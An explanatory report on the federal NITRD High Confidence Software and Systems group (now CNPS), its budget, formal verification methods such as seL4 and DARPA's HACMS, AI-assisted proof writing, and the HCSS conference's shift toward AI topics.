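# The NITRD High Confidence Software and Systems Group and Federal Research on Verifiable Systems

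## Who coordinates federal research on dependable software, and with what money

The Computing-Enabled Networked Physical Systems (CNPS) Interagency Working Group is a committee of officials from US agencies with a stake in software that must not fail, such as that in aircraft, medical devices and power grids. The officials share research plans and look for work their agencies can do together. The effort began in the late 1990s as High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS). The group and its budget category no longer use that name, but an annual conference that the National Security Agency (NSA) sponsors still does.

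The group is part of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, through which agencies coordinate computing research. Congress created the program with the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. According to NITRD, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council manages the program under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and a National Coordination Office provides staff, planning help and places to meet. The interagency working groups report to the subcommittee. Each is a standing group of agency officials who share plans in one research area, and none has its own research budget.

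NITRD records spending under subject categories called program component areas, which are separate from its working groups. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists 12 of them for the fiscal 2026 budget, and each agency reports its spending under whichever category fits best. One category, CNPS, shares its name with a working group, but the group does not control the category's money.

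An elevator can illustrate the field's main terms. It is a cyber-physical system because its software reads door sensors and drives a motor. A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do, such as never moving the car while a door is open. Verification means checking whether the elevator obeys that rule. Validation means checking whether the rules are the ones people need, since an elevator can obey a four-second door limit and still close on someone with a walker. Formal methods use mathematical logic to write such rules and to prove or check them. A checking tool might work through every combination of door, motor and button states that the controller can reach, while a test rider would try only some. Assurance is justified confidence that the elevator has the stated property, based on evidence that others can check. An inspection record that a second inspector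 can repeat is a start toward such evidence, whereas a mechanic's word is not enough.

### From HCSS to CNPS

The HCSS group existed by 1998, when Andy Arenth of the NSA began a term as co-chair. The HCSS Coordinating Group's white paper of January 10, 2001, *High Confidence Software and Systems Research Needs*, gives the fullest early account of what its members wanted. The group then had seven members: the NSA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They defined a high confidence system as one that "behaves in a well-understood and predictable fashion", withstands attacks and natural hazards, and does not cause accidents.

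The group's main complaint was that certification depended almost entirely on testing, which made software expensive to certify and still left many failure conditions untried. The analytic methods of the time did not scale. If two components can each be in 1,000 states, the pair can be in a million, so a method that works on each alone may fail on both together. Model checking, a formal method in which a tool searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule, had dramatically improved chip design but remained largely undeveloped for software. The group also conceded that nobody understood well how dependability changes when control passes from people to highly automated systems.

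It proposed theory, then tools, then engineering trials at industrial scale, then pilot projects with real users. The later stages mattered because techniques that work on small examples often fail on large ones. The group's five technology goals included cutting the effort and cost of certification and measuring whether the new methods raised confidence at a reasonable price.

In *High Confidence Software & Systems Report to PITAC*, Sastry, Gill and Koob (2001) told a presidential advisory committee in May that HCSS now had its own budget category. They also summarized five workshops held the year before on aviation, medical devices, embedded systems and the infrastructure of encryption keys. The medical workshop found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about five people working on software certification, who could only advise on best practice.

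HCSS was called a coordinating group for more than a decade. It has that title on an organization chart from NITRD (2007), on the web page *High Confidence Software and Systems Coordinating Group (HCSS CG)* (2008) and in a NITRD site map from 2013, when only the groups for cybersecurity and high-end computing were interagency working groups. During that time its subject was shifting toward cyber-physical systems, which already led the HCSS research priorities in NITRD's plans for fiscal 2009, nearly ten years before the category's name reflected the change.

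A second group, the Cyber Physical Systems (CPS) Senior Steering Group, formed alongside it. *Winning the Future with Science and Technology for 21st Century Smart Systems*, which the group published in 2011, contains the best argument for having such groups. It says that building cyber-physical systems with real assurance takes more effort than any single organization or industry can manage. In digital instruments and controls for the nuclear navy, verification and validation took nine times as much effort as the rest of development. Agencies that worked on the problem separately would waste money and move too slowly.

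By early 2013 the two groups' work overlapped. NITRD described the HCSS group's field as including cyber-physical systems (CPS), while the steering group coordinated programs, budgets and policy recommendations for the same systems. NITRD later raised both groups to the same rank. Its supplement for fiscal 2018, *The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2017), lists an HCSS Interagency Working Group and a CPS Interagency Working Group, so HCSS formally held that title at least in October 2017. The HCSS group dealt with reliable and secure design, and the CPS group with joining computers to physical equipment. All nine members NITRD lists for the CPS group are also listed for HCSS.

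The budget category changed separately from the groups. According to NITRD's log of changes, robotics left the HCSS category in fiscal 2017 for a new category of its own, and HCSS became CNPS in fiscal 2018. The fiscal 2018 supplement marks CNPS as "new" in one table, but a note under a chart describes the scope and agency reporting as "essentially unchanged". The second description fits the log better, and NITRD plots HCSS and CNPS as one continuous line. The 2017 definition of CNPS names verification, validation, assurance and certification, but the one-sentence definition that NITRD gave agencies for fiscal 2026 mentions none of them, only systems that are "complex, highly-reliable, real-time, networked, and/or hybrid".

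By November 2024, a single CNPS group had replaced the HCSS and CPS groups in NITRD's list (NITRD, 2024), but none of these documents gives the date of the merger. NITRD dates the CNPS group to 2013, although its October 2017 list contains no group of that name. The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that the CPS steering group became a working group in 2013 and NITRD kept that date for its successor.

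An August 2015 review of NITRD by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2015) may have prompted these changes. PCAST called for a refreshed research portfolio. Many of the categories dated from 1995, according to the White House's *PCAST Assesses Federal Information Technology R&D* (2015), and PCAST proposed eight new ones from fiscal 2017. The Computing Community Consortium (2015), a body of computing researchers, reported that PCAST also wanted NITRD to define the purpose of each type of group and how to start and end one. According to PCAST's slides, earlier advice to modernize the structure had not been followed.

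This time NITRD acted within months. In January 2016 its subcommittee set up a committee to revise the categories, starting with the budget year the advisers had named. NITRD reported that it was also acting on their recommendations about coordination. The review therefore very probably prompted the overhaul, even though NITRD settled on ten categories rather than eight. The review's influence on HCSS is harder to show, because NITRD attributed the changes to a fast-moving field and gave no separate reason for turning HCSS into CNPS.

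### What the group can do, and who belongs to it

A working group relies on information and persuasion. Its members can compare plans before their agencies commit money, hold workshops, write joint strategies and coordinate their calls for proposals. The HCSS agencies' plans for fiscal 2018 included an annual exposition of tools that search source code for flaws, and nine of the agencies evaluated research proposals together. Cooperation goes further in NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems program, in which NIH and the Departments of Transportation, Homeland Security and Agriculture take part.

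The group cannot award grants or require an agency to fund anything. When researchers and aviation specialists met at DARPA in June 2000, they agreed that the field needed a program on high confidence software centered on a serious aviation problem. The participants could only recommend that someone propose such a program to DARPA's management, as Sastry and colleagues recorded.

The effort's results therefore depend on what the agencies choose to do. NSF pays for university research and reports more CNPS spending than any other agency. NITRD's November 2024 list includes NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems program and its Formal Methods in the Field program, which has formal methods specialists work on the design of practical systems.

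The NSA helps lead the group and does its own research. Its work for fiscal 2009 included cryptographic software and hardware with assurance that the implementation is correct. The 2024 list includes its Formal Methods and Tools project, on detecting and influencing unexpected behavior in complex future systems. DARPA supplied one of the HCSS co-chairs in 2001. Its entry in the 2024 list is PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), which develops automated formal methods tools that fit into ordinary software development.

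NASA's work in this area has mostly been on aviation. Its named effort closest to the HCSS agenda is Assurance of Flight-Critical Systems, listed in the October 2017 NITRD supplement. NASA shared this effort with the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It covered airworthiness requirements for unmanned aircraft and formal models of air traffic management. It is uncertain whether the effort continues. The 2024 list includes NASA as a member of the CNPS group but has no NASA program under it.

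Other members include NIST, which works on standards and test methods, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices. The FAA, which certifies aircraft, took part in the HCSS group in 2001 and 2017 but is not on the 2024 list for CNPS. The Transportation Department's only entries on that list are its highway and road-safety agencies. NITRD counts 23 participating agencies in total.

NITRD's page for the group lists William Bradley Martin of the NSA's research directorate as its only chair. An undated NITRD list of chairs adds David Corman as co-chair. Both pages list Martin, but they cannot both be current, so Corman's position is uncertain.

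### Reading the budget

The figures below, in millions of dollars, are all the amounts agencies reported under CNPS in the 2026 supplement. "Department of War" is the supplement's name for the Defense Department.

| Agency | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 112.1 | 129.9 | 37.0 |
| Department of Energy | 41.7 | 64.8 | 9.9 |
| Department of War, without DARPA | 25.8 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
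| NIH | 15.5 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| NIST | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| NASA | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Department of Agriculture | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Department of Transportation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 215.9 | 252.2 | 91.5 |

The 2024 column in the table is final budget authority, the sum agencies had legal permission to commit. The 2025 column is an estimate based on what Congress enacted. The 2026 column is only what the President requested in May 2025. Congress may appropriate more, less or nothing, so this column shows the administration's priorities rather than what laboratories received. NITRD published the table in May 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year, and still warned that the 2026 numbers "do not necessarily reflect final spending". The supplement, which was still the latest one on NITRD's overview page of May 8, 2026, gives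 neither the sums Congress enacted for 2026 nor the request for 2027.

The request would cut CNPS by 64 percent from the 2025 estimate, compared with 33 percent for NITRD as a whole. NSF and the Department of Energy would account for 92 percent of the dollar reduction. NASA's CNPS funding would stay flat, and the small amounts for Homeland Security and Transportation would rise.

NITRD explains the cuts across nearly all its categories by saying that agencies usually spend more on computing research than they request, and that they are also looking for savings. The first explanation is reasonable but cannot explain much of the cut here. In the fiscal 2018 supplement, the CNPS request was 9 percent below the previous year's enacted level, a much smaller gap than 64 percent.

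CNPS spending rose from $147.7 million in 2016 to $215.9 million in 2024, not adjusted for inflation. Well over half of that increase comes from the Department of Energy, which reported nothing under the category in 2016 and $41.7 million in 2024. The tables don't distinguish how much of the department's increase was new research and how much was existing work moved from another category.

NITRD also asks agencies how much of their spending outside the artificial intelligence category supports AI. Within CNPS, they reported 62.9 million dollars for 2025, a quarter of the CNPS total, and 13.1 million in the 2026 request, about a seventh. The AI category itself was 2,357.4 million in 2025 and 1,834.0 million in 2026.

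These figures don't give a total for federal research on assurance, because much of that research is counted elsewhere. DARPA has a line in the supplement but reports nothing under CNPS, the group's budget category. The NSA, one of whose officials leads the group, has no line. NITRD said in 2017 that the NSA "does not report NITRD funding", and in 2026 the NSA is not among the offices listed as included in the Department of War's total.

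NITRD tells agencies to report each activity under the category most specific to it, and at least three other categories take in assurance work:

- Cyber Security and Privacy covers the trustworthiness of computing systems. DARPA reported 261.9 million dollars there for 2025 and requested 195.6 million for 2026.
- Electronics for Networking and Information Technology includes formal verification of hardware, alongside chip materials and manufacturing. DARPA accounts for 1,001.2 million of the 1,071.3 million requested for 2026.
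- Software Productivity, Sustainability, and Quality has "assurance" in its definition. Its 2026 request is 178.3 million dollars, of which 133.9 million belongs to NIH.

NITRD's 2024 list puts DARPA's PROVERS program under both the CNPS group and the cybersecurity group. DARPA reports no CNPS money, so the spending on PROVERS must be counted in another category, most likely cybersecurity.

Adding the categories together would not help, since most of the work in them has nothing to do with assurance. CNPS has the same problem on a smaller scale. It includes research on resilient cities, and the 2024 list of NIH projects for the CNPS group includes a study of chronic pain in lupus patients. Because the CNPS total takes in a good deal of other work but leaves out DARPA and the NSA, readers can't tell from NITRD's tables whether it overstates or understates spending on assurance research.

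PCAST returned to the subject in the report announced in the White House's *PCAST Releases Report Reviewing the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024). It advised clearly separating how NITRD's groups are organized from how its budget categories are defined, and letting the groups form, change and close as their users need. The 2017 supplement had matched each category with its working groups. The 2026 supplement describes the categories and the agencies that report under them, but omits the working groups.

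## How to show that software does what it should

The methods federal agencies have funded since the HCSS group's 2001 white paper fit into a single procedure. Engineers state a property, model the system and its surroundings, choose a method, and prove or check the property. They then show that the result applies to the code that runs, list their assumptions, and repeat the work when the code changes.

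### A one-line example

Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, and computes each midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, where lo and hi are 32-bit signed integers. The largest number such an integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. If lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000, which is too large. On common hardware it wraps around to -794,967,296, and the program returns a midpoint of -397,483,648. A tester who tried only short lists would never see the fault.

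The property to prove is that whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the result lies between lo and hi and no intermediate value overflows the 32-bit range.

Next the engineer needs a model, a mathematical description of the system and whatever it depends on. Here the model only has to describe the computer's arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineer treats integers as unbounded, as in school mathematics. Then lo ≤ hi gives 2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi, and halving puts the result between lo and hi. The overflow condition also holds, because unbounded integers have no limit to exceed. A proof checker would accept this proof that the faulty program is correct, because every step is valid, but the computer's integers are bounded. With 32-bit arithmetic in the model, the proof fails at the addition, and the pair of numbers above is a counterexample.

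A common repair is lo + (hi - lo) / 2, and its proof takes three steps:

1. The difference hi - lo is at least 0 because lo ≤ hi. It is at most hi because lo ≥ 0. The subtraction therefore cannot overflow.
2. Halving the difference and rounding down gives a number between 0 and hi - lo.
3. Adding that number to lo gives at least lo and at most lo + (hi - lo), which is hi. The addition cannot overflow either, and the result is in the required range.

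For the pair above, the repaired program returns 1,750,000,000. The first step of the proof is valid only if lo is non-negative. With lo = -2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the subtraction would overflow, so the proof does not cover calls with a negative lo.

Real projects face the same choice of model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The translation of the function that counts the numbers in a range keeps the original's wrap-around arithmetic. Before proving anything about a translation, the agents compared its results with real Python's on at least 50,000 inputs and treated any difference as an error in the translation.

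### Choosing a method

The main methods differ in how much they can guarantee and how much work they take.

| Method | How it works | What a clean result guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A tool examines code without running it and tracks approximations, such as the range of each variable | If the tool is sound, the code is free of a few fixed kinds of error | Little work per program, but some false alarms |
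| Model checking | A tool searches the states that a model can reach | The rule holds in every state searched | Someone must write the model, and the number of states grows very fast |
| Automated solvers | A tool turns the program and the property into a logical formula and looks for a counterexample | The property holds for every input the formula covers | Engineers often have to add hints, and the solver may give up |
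| Interactive theorem proving | A person or an AI system writes a proof, and a small program checks each step | Any property that someone can state, up to complete correctness against a specification | By far the most labor, and traditionally rare expertise |

A static analyzer that tracks only ranges would flag the faulty addition in the midpoint program. It would also raise a false alarm on the repaired version, because separate ranges for lo and hi do not record that lo never exceeds hi. A model checker that tried all 2.3 billion billion valid pairs at a billion a second would take about 73 years. A solver avoids this enumeration by representing each bit as a true-or-false variable and determining whether any assignment breaks the property. It finds a bad pair for the faulty version and proves that none exists for the repaired one. An interactive proof would consist of the three steps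 above, written out for the checker.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) ranks the methods in much the same way. Its example of an analysis that takes little effort is Infer, a static analyzer at Facebook that checked a code change in less than ten minutes. Infer proved only that the code had no resource leaks and never used a reference that points to nothing. Amazon Web Services used model checking on the designs of systems so large that one-in-a-million events happen every second.

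Solvers have become much faster. On the same computer, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to finish 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. But solvers still need human help. The project behind Dafny, a solver-based programming language, acknowledges in *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) that users often have to write logical annotations that most developers have never learned. As an example of the work interactive proof requires, the paper cites CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

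### Tying the proof to the code, and keeping it there

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and a compiler bug can make the compiled program lack a property that was proved for the source. One remedy is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert. Another is to prove the property directly for the compiled program, so that the compiler does not have to be trusted. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges), proved their C code correct and then showed that the compiled version had the same meaning.

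The list of assumptions shows users where bugs can still be. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported that a tool had found 325 bugs in C compilers by generating random test programs. CompCert had bugs too, but they were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. Fisher and colleagues recount that six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle stages.

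A more recent case repeats the midpoint mistake. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes using an AI agent to attack a compression library. The library had a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. After 105 million random trials, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every Lean program. To reserve memory, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. For a request near the 64-bit limit, the sum wrapped around, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes for a far larger amount of data. The agent also crashed the library through its archive reader, which had no proofs.

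Engineers use tests to check code that they have not proved correct. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an interpreter with a machine-checked core inside a small unverified layer of C++. The whole program passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million random inputs without a crash. These results are good evidence, but they are weaker than the proof of the core.

When the code changes, the old proof may no longer apply. Proof tools can replay it automatically and show which parts need repair. For a large system, these repairs are ongoing work, and the seL4 developers have to maintain their proofs along with the kernel.

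### HACMS

In the 2010s DARPA tried these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open to everyone in the program and one restricted. The aircraft pair was an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The program also covered automobiles.

In a final report for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017), a red team of professional attackers described testing the vehicles before and after the researchers secured them. The team had six weeks with each version, with access to the source code and all the design documents, but had to attack remotely. In the first round, the team found serious flaws in every original vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer.

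The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages designed to rule out memory errors. They proved that the new software was memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it should not. They also proved that it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team could not break into the new software, which at that stage had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and lacked some of the original's navigation functions.

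For the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the quadcopter's computers in two. Verified software for communicating with the ground ran on one side, and ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application ran on the other. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly. This time the red team started inside the Linux half with full administrator rights. It attacked the quadcopter in flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

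Six weeks without a break-in is modest evidence by itself, since a better team or a longer test might have succeeded. The second test is stronger evidence because it challenged a specific property that the seL4 developers had proved, which is that the kernel can keep its partitions separate. Attackers who already controlled one partition could not get out of it. The result also suggests that engineers need not verify everything on a vehicle if they verify the part that confines the rest.

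The program's proofs assumed that the hardware was correct and did not cover physical attacks. Jamming could still keep messages from reaching the quadcopter. Fisher and colleagues also limit their claims to security flaws caused by coding errors, which excludes weak passwords, bad configuration and misuse by authorized users.

### The Formal Methods at Scale workshops

HACMS was one of the successes that participants cited at two workshops in the fall of 2019. According to *Formal Methods at Scale*, a page on CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers, the Special Cyber Operations Research and Engineering (SCORE) Subcommittee convened the workshops. SCORE is part of the same White House council as the NITRD subcommittee. NITRD's coordination office published the workshop report, and the report's catalog record is dated May 2022.

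William Bradley Martin of the NSA, who helps lead NITRD's CNPS group, had earlier chaired SCORE, according to a short biography on SoS-VO's *PANEL* page. Martin opened the East Coast meeting in Arlington, Virginia, where the speakers included people from Microsoft, Facebook, Collins Aerospace and DARPA. Lincoln, Scherlis and colleagues write in *Overview of Formal Methods at Scale (FM@Scale) Workshops* that the workshops were meant to identify successes and barriers and to find ways to use formal methods more widely.

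According to NITRD's *Formal Methods at Scale 2019 Workshops Report*, the tools could for decades handle only systems of modest size, and students learned little about them, partly because the field was seen as theory with no affordable use. Fisher and colleagues had already cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide, and they listed slower software and later product launches as further obstacles. The workshop report says that "revolutionary advances" in tools and training had since made larger projects affordable for professional engineers. Its contributors were invited experts, many of whom built or funded such tools, so the claim of affordability needs checking against actual projects.

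Military adoption was slower than the HACMS results might suggest. The program's leaders hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs, and that contractors would then reuse the skill on products such as insulin pumps. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale*, a paper for the workshops, that a defense authorization act took the smaller step of directing the Defense Department to study the HACMS tools. DARPA says the tools have since moved into parts of the government and into defense and commercial companies. It has pushed for wider military adoption since 2025. A study or demonstration costs a program office little, but requiring proofs in a contract would commit it to paying for the proofs and their maintenance.

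### How costs are changing

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of how much work a proof takes. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of C. They then spent 11 person-years proving the code correct and nine on the tools they needed, so the usual figure for verification is 20 person-years. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines.

AI systems have since taken over much of the proof writing. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well, because a checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) tested the idea in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* on xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the project took 102 days, including building its framework. The proof covers the compiled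 kernel running on several processor cores, and the work exposed 11 bugs.

The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 times the length of the code, compared with about 48 times for seL4. AI has made proofs much easier to write but not shorter. People still did the design, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Unlike seL4's theorem, the xv6 theorem does not show that one process cannot leak data to another. It also does not show that programs keep making progress.

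Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on October 22, reports a broader result. Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Theorem used the Claude model to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

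These guarantees apply to single-threaded programs that run on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux. They cover only the parts of a library that the test programs exercise. A library could return a wrong answer and still satisfy the property, unless the test included an assertion that caught it. Claude also patched bugs during the work, so the proofs for some libraries apply only to the repaired code. It found no proof for some other test programs.

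Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on other processors and combine them with a more complicated standard library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first proof for a complete program on x86, the design in most desktop computers and servers. The proof assumes one specific processor and an operating system on which memory requests never fail. The gap between the software that has been proved and the software that people install is closing quickly, but proofs for installed software are still uncommon.

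### When there is nothing to prove

Cheaper proofs do not help if no one can write down what a system should do. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal methods research, argued in *Specifications Don't Exist* (June 2025) that this is usually the case. He says verified compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries are expensive, but people know how to build them because their purpose has a clean mathematical description. In his account, a web browser has no such description, and its developers rely on manuals, tests, slide decks and habits that cover different parts of the system and contradict one another.

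Dodds's best evidence is the PDF file format, which is hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own way. As a result, nobody can say whether most files in a large collection are valid. Galois spent several years on a formal PDF specification for DARPA's SafeDocs project, but the result matches neither what real readers do nor what its authors think readers should do. Dodds expects that once proofs are easy to produce, engineers will verify the compilers and microkernels and then get stuck.

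The best reply is that many valuable properties need very little specification. A developer can require that a PDF reader never write outside its own memory without defining what a correct PDF reader does. Dodds grants part of this, noting that the Rust programming language guarantees memory safety for ordinary code without a description of what each program is for. Dodds also calls a test a limited kind of specification that developers already write, and Anthropic's fuzz tests served as such specifications. In HACMS, a short rule that the quadcopter must drop unauthenticated messages blocked a whole class of attacks.

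A property can be too narrow to be useful, however. When Andrews and Zhang first asked their agents to prove something about every Python function, all the proofs were valid, but a review found useful ones for fewer than half of the functions it checked. One proof showed that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. Their reviewers now ask whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy the property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models.

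Dodds is therefore right about complete correctness, and the reply is right about many of the flaws that attackers use. An agency that buys a PDF reader could reasonably ask for a proof that no file can make the reader corrupt memory, but not for a proof that it displays every file correctly, because the people who write PDF software have not agreed on what correct display would mean.

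## How the HCSS conference selects and spreads the work

The HCSS conference brings together the researchers who develop these methods, the officials who fund them, and the engineers who might use them. It meets for three days each spring, usually in Annapolis, Maryland.

The conference began at the NSA. Martin (2011), in *High Confidence Software and Systems*, describes a design team that formed there in fiscal 2000 to build the agency's expertise in the subject. The team planned to develop theory and tools and then try them in engineering experiments, a sequence similar to the one the HCSS Coordinating Group proposed in its 2001 white paper. The earliest meeting in the HCSS archive is from 2001.

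NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2005 Budget* calls the 2004 meeting the NSA's conference and reports that several other agencies in the coordinating group took part. The group held its own verification workshop the day before. By 2016 the group and the conference were more closely tied, at least formally, since HCSS's program booklet, *The Sixteenth Annual High Confidence Software and Systems Conference* (2016), names the group as the sponsor. NITRD's groups have no research budgets, so a member agency probably paid for the conference, most likely the NSA. For 2026, HCSS's *Call for Presentations* lists the NSA as the only sponsor.

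The 2026 co-chairs were Mike Dodds, then at Galois, and Sandeep Neema of Vanderbilt University, who had managed DARPA programs including Assured Autonomy. Their steering group of 17 included three people from DARPA and one from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most of the others worked for universities or companies, including Brad Martin, whom the conference now lists at Galois. He appears to be the William Bradley Martin whom NITRD lists as the CNPS group's chair from the NSA, so NITRD's page is probably out of date.

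The speaker list gives some idea of who attends the conference. HCSS (2025) lists 26 talks, not counting a panel. Twelve of the speakers or teams came from universities and eight from companies. Two came from national laboratories, two from the nonprofit research organizations SRI and MITRE, and two from government research funders, DARPA and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. None came from a regulator or from an office that buys systems.

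### Choosing the talks

Vanderbilt University's *Call for Presentations* for the 2026 conference, scheduled for May 11 to 13, gives a deadline of January 19 for abstracts and February 17 for decisions. Applicants upload an abstract of one page or less, and anyone can nominate another speaker in a paragraph. Both abstracts and nominations should explain why the talk matters to the conference's audience and which of the year's themes it fits, if any.

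The organizers want experience reports and technical talks. An experience report describes what happened when people used a method on a real system. It need not be very technical, but it should rest on data and direct experience. A technical talk presents a new method in a way that specialists in other areas can follow, and emphasizes how to use it in practice.

Accepted speakers later submit a final abstract, which HCSS (2026) publishes on its website and in "informal proceedings." Other conferences in the field publish full, peer-reviewed papers. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026), for example, runs to 768 pages. Reviewers of a full paper can look for gaps in a proof or unfair comparisons in an experiment. A committee with a one-page abstract can judge whether a talk is relevant and whether the speaker seems likely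 to deliver it, but it can't check the result.

The conference can accept material that a journal would not. In 2025 DARPA introduced an upcoming program there, and in 2026 a Pentagon official asked for comments on an unfinished strategy. A company can also report on a tool without writing a research paper. But the fact that a talk was included in the conference is no evidence that its claims are true, so a reader who wants to rely on it has to find the paper, code or proof behind it.

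### Reports from working systems

Two talks on the 2023 program came from Amazon's cloud business, and both concern access control, the rules about who may do what. Zelkova checks the policies that customers write to protect their data. One careless rule among many can open private files to the public. Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that the policy would allow but the customer would not want, such as a stranger's request to read a file. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the policy does not give strangers access.

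The talk's title was "Zelkova: A Billion SMT Queries a Day". SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and SMT solvers can reason about numbers and text as well as true-or-false variables. A billion queries a day is about 11,600 every second. This volume is very strong evidence that formal methods can run as a routine service for people who have never heard of them, but it does not measure how many leaks the service has prevented. Zelkova also had an advantage that many projects lack, because Amazon can supply a ready-made specification, "strangers must not read this", that is useful to a great many customers.

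Cedar is a language in which developers write the access rules for their own applications. In what they call verification-guided development, its engineers write a small, simple model of the language and prove properties of the model, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. They write the fast production version separately and compare the two on many random inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did with their translations of Python. The proofs cover only the model, so Cedar's production code has weaker assurance than seL4's. But engineers can make the production code faster without redoing the proofs, as long as it still behaves like the model.

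In 2026, Cole Schlesinger of Galois gave a talk on computer networks. Operators usually learn of a mistake in a network's configuration after it has blocked or exposed some traffic. The Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Proactive Network Verification with 5STARS* explains that Galois's 5STARS system instead reads the configuration and works out every path a packet could take. It could show, for example, that no route leads from a hospital's guest Wi-Fi to its infusion pumps, or identify the route if one exists. Galois reports that the system analyzes mid-sized networks in seconds, and has used it on hospital networks in a federal health research program. The abstract doesn't say how many faults the system found there, but it cites a 2024 paper on a fast checker for the mathematical theory that 5STARS uses, so specialists can examine at least part of the basis for Galois's claims.

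### The turn toward AI

AI came to dominate the talks within two years. The table below counts talks whose titles mention AI, machine learning, neural networks, language models or neurosymbolic methods (which combine learned models with logic). It leaves out panels and introductions.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All talks | 28 | 26 |
| Titles that mention AI | 2 | 16 |
| AI used to build or check software | 0 | 8 |
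| Assurance of AI systems | 2 | 5 |
| Both, or unclear from the title | 0 | 3 |

Titles are a rough guide to what a talk covers, and two more of the 2023 talks, on autonomous systems and data-driven design, might count under a looser test. Even so, the change is far too large to be explained by how the talks were titled.

The conference was already covering the assurance of AI in 2017, when John Launchbury of DARPA opened a day partly on "Assurance for AI" with a keynote on the difficulties (HCSS 2017). Using AI to reduce the work of assuring other systems is newer. Speakers in 2025 described using language models to design security protocols and test software, as one would expect now that proofs take less work.

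For 2026 the organizers gave the two subjects separate themes, "AI as an Enabler" and "Assuring AI", and added a third, "Beyond AI", for work that does not depend on AI. Seven of the 20 titles on the HCSS (2026) poster list mention AI or machine learning. Others cover post-quantum cryptography, memory-safe hardware and side-channel leaks. Plenty of the older work continues, but the lower share of AI titles does not mean that interest in AI has fallen, because a poster list is a poor proxy for the main program.

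The organizers use "Assuring AI" in a narrow sense, treating AI models and coding assistants as parts of a software supply chain. They ask for two kinds of evidence about these parts. Extrinsic evidence is a record of where something came from, such as which model wrote a piece of code. Intrinsic evidence comes from examining the code or the model itself for faults and malicious behavior. Neither kind would establish that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, though some intrinsic tests could be relevant to that question.

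Two 2026 talks illustrate the difference between the themes. Kiniry's *Autonomous Formal Methods* describes a team of AI agents at the company Sigil Logic that write specifications, find gaps in designs and prepare documents for certification. The agents record how each piece of evidence was produced, which would help an outsider check it. The claim that they save a lot of effort is based on the company's own case studies.

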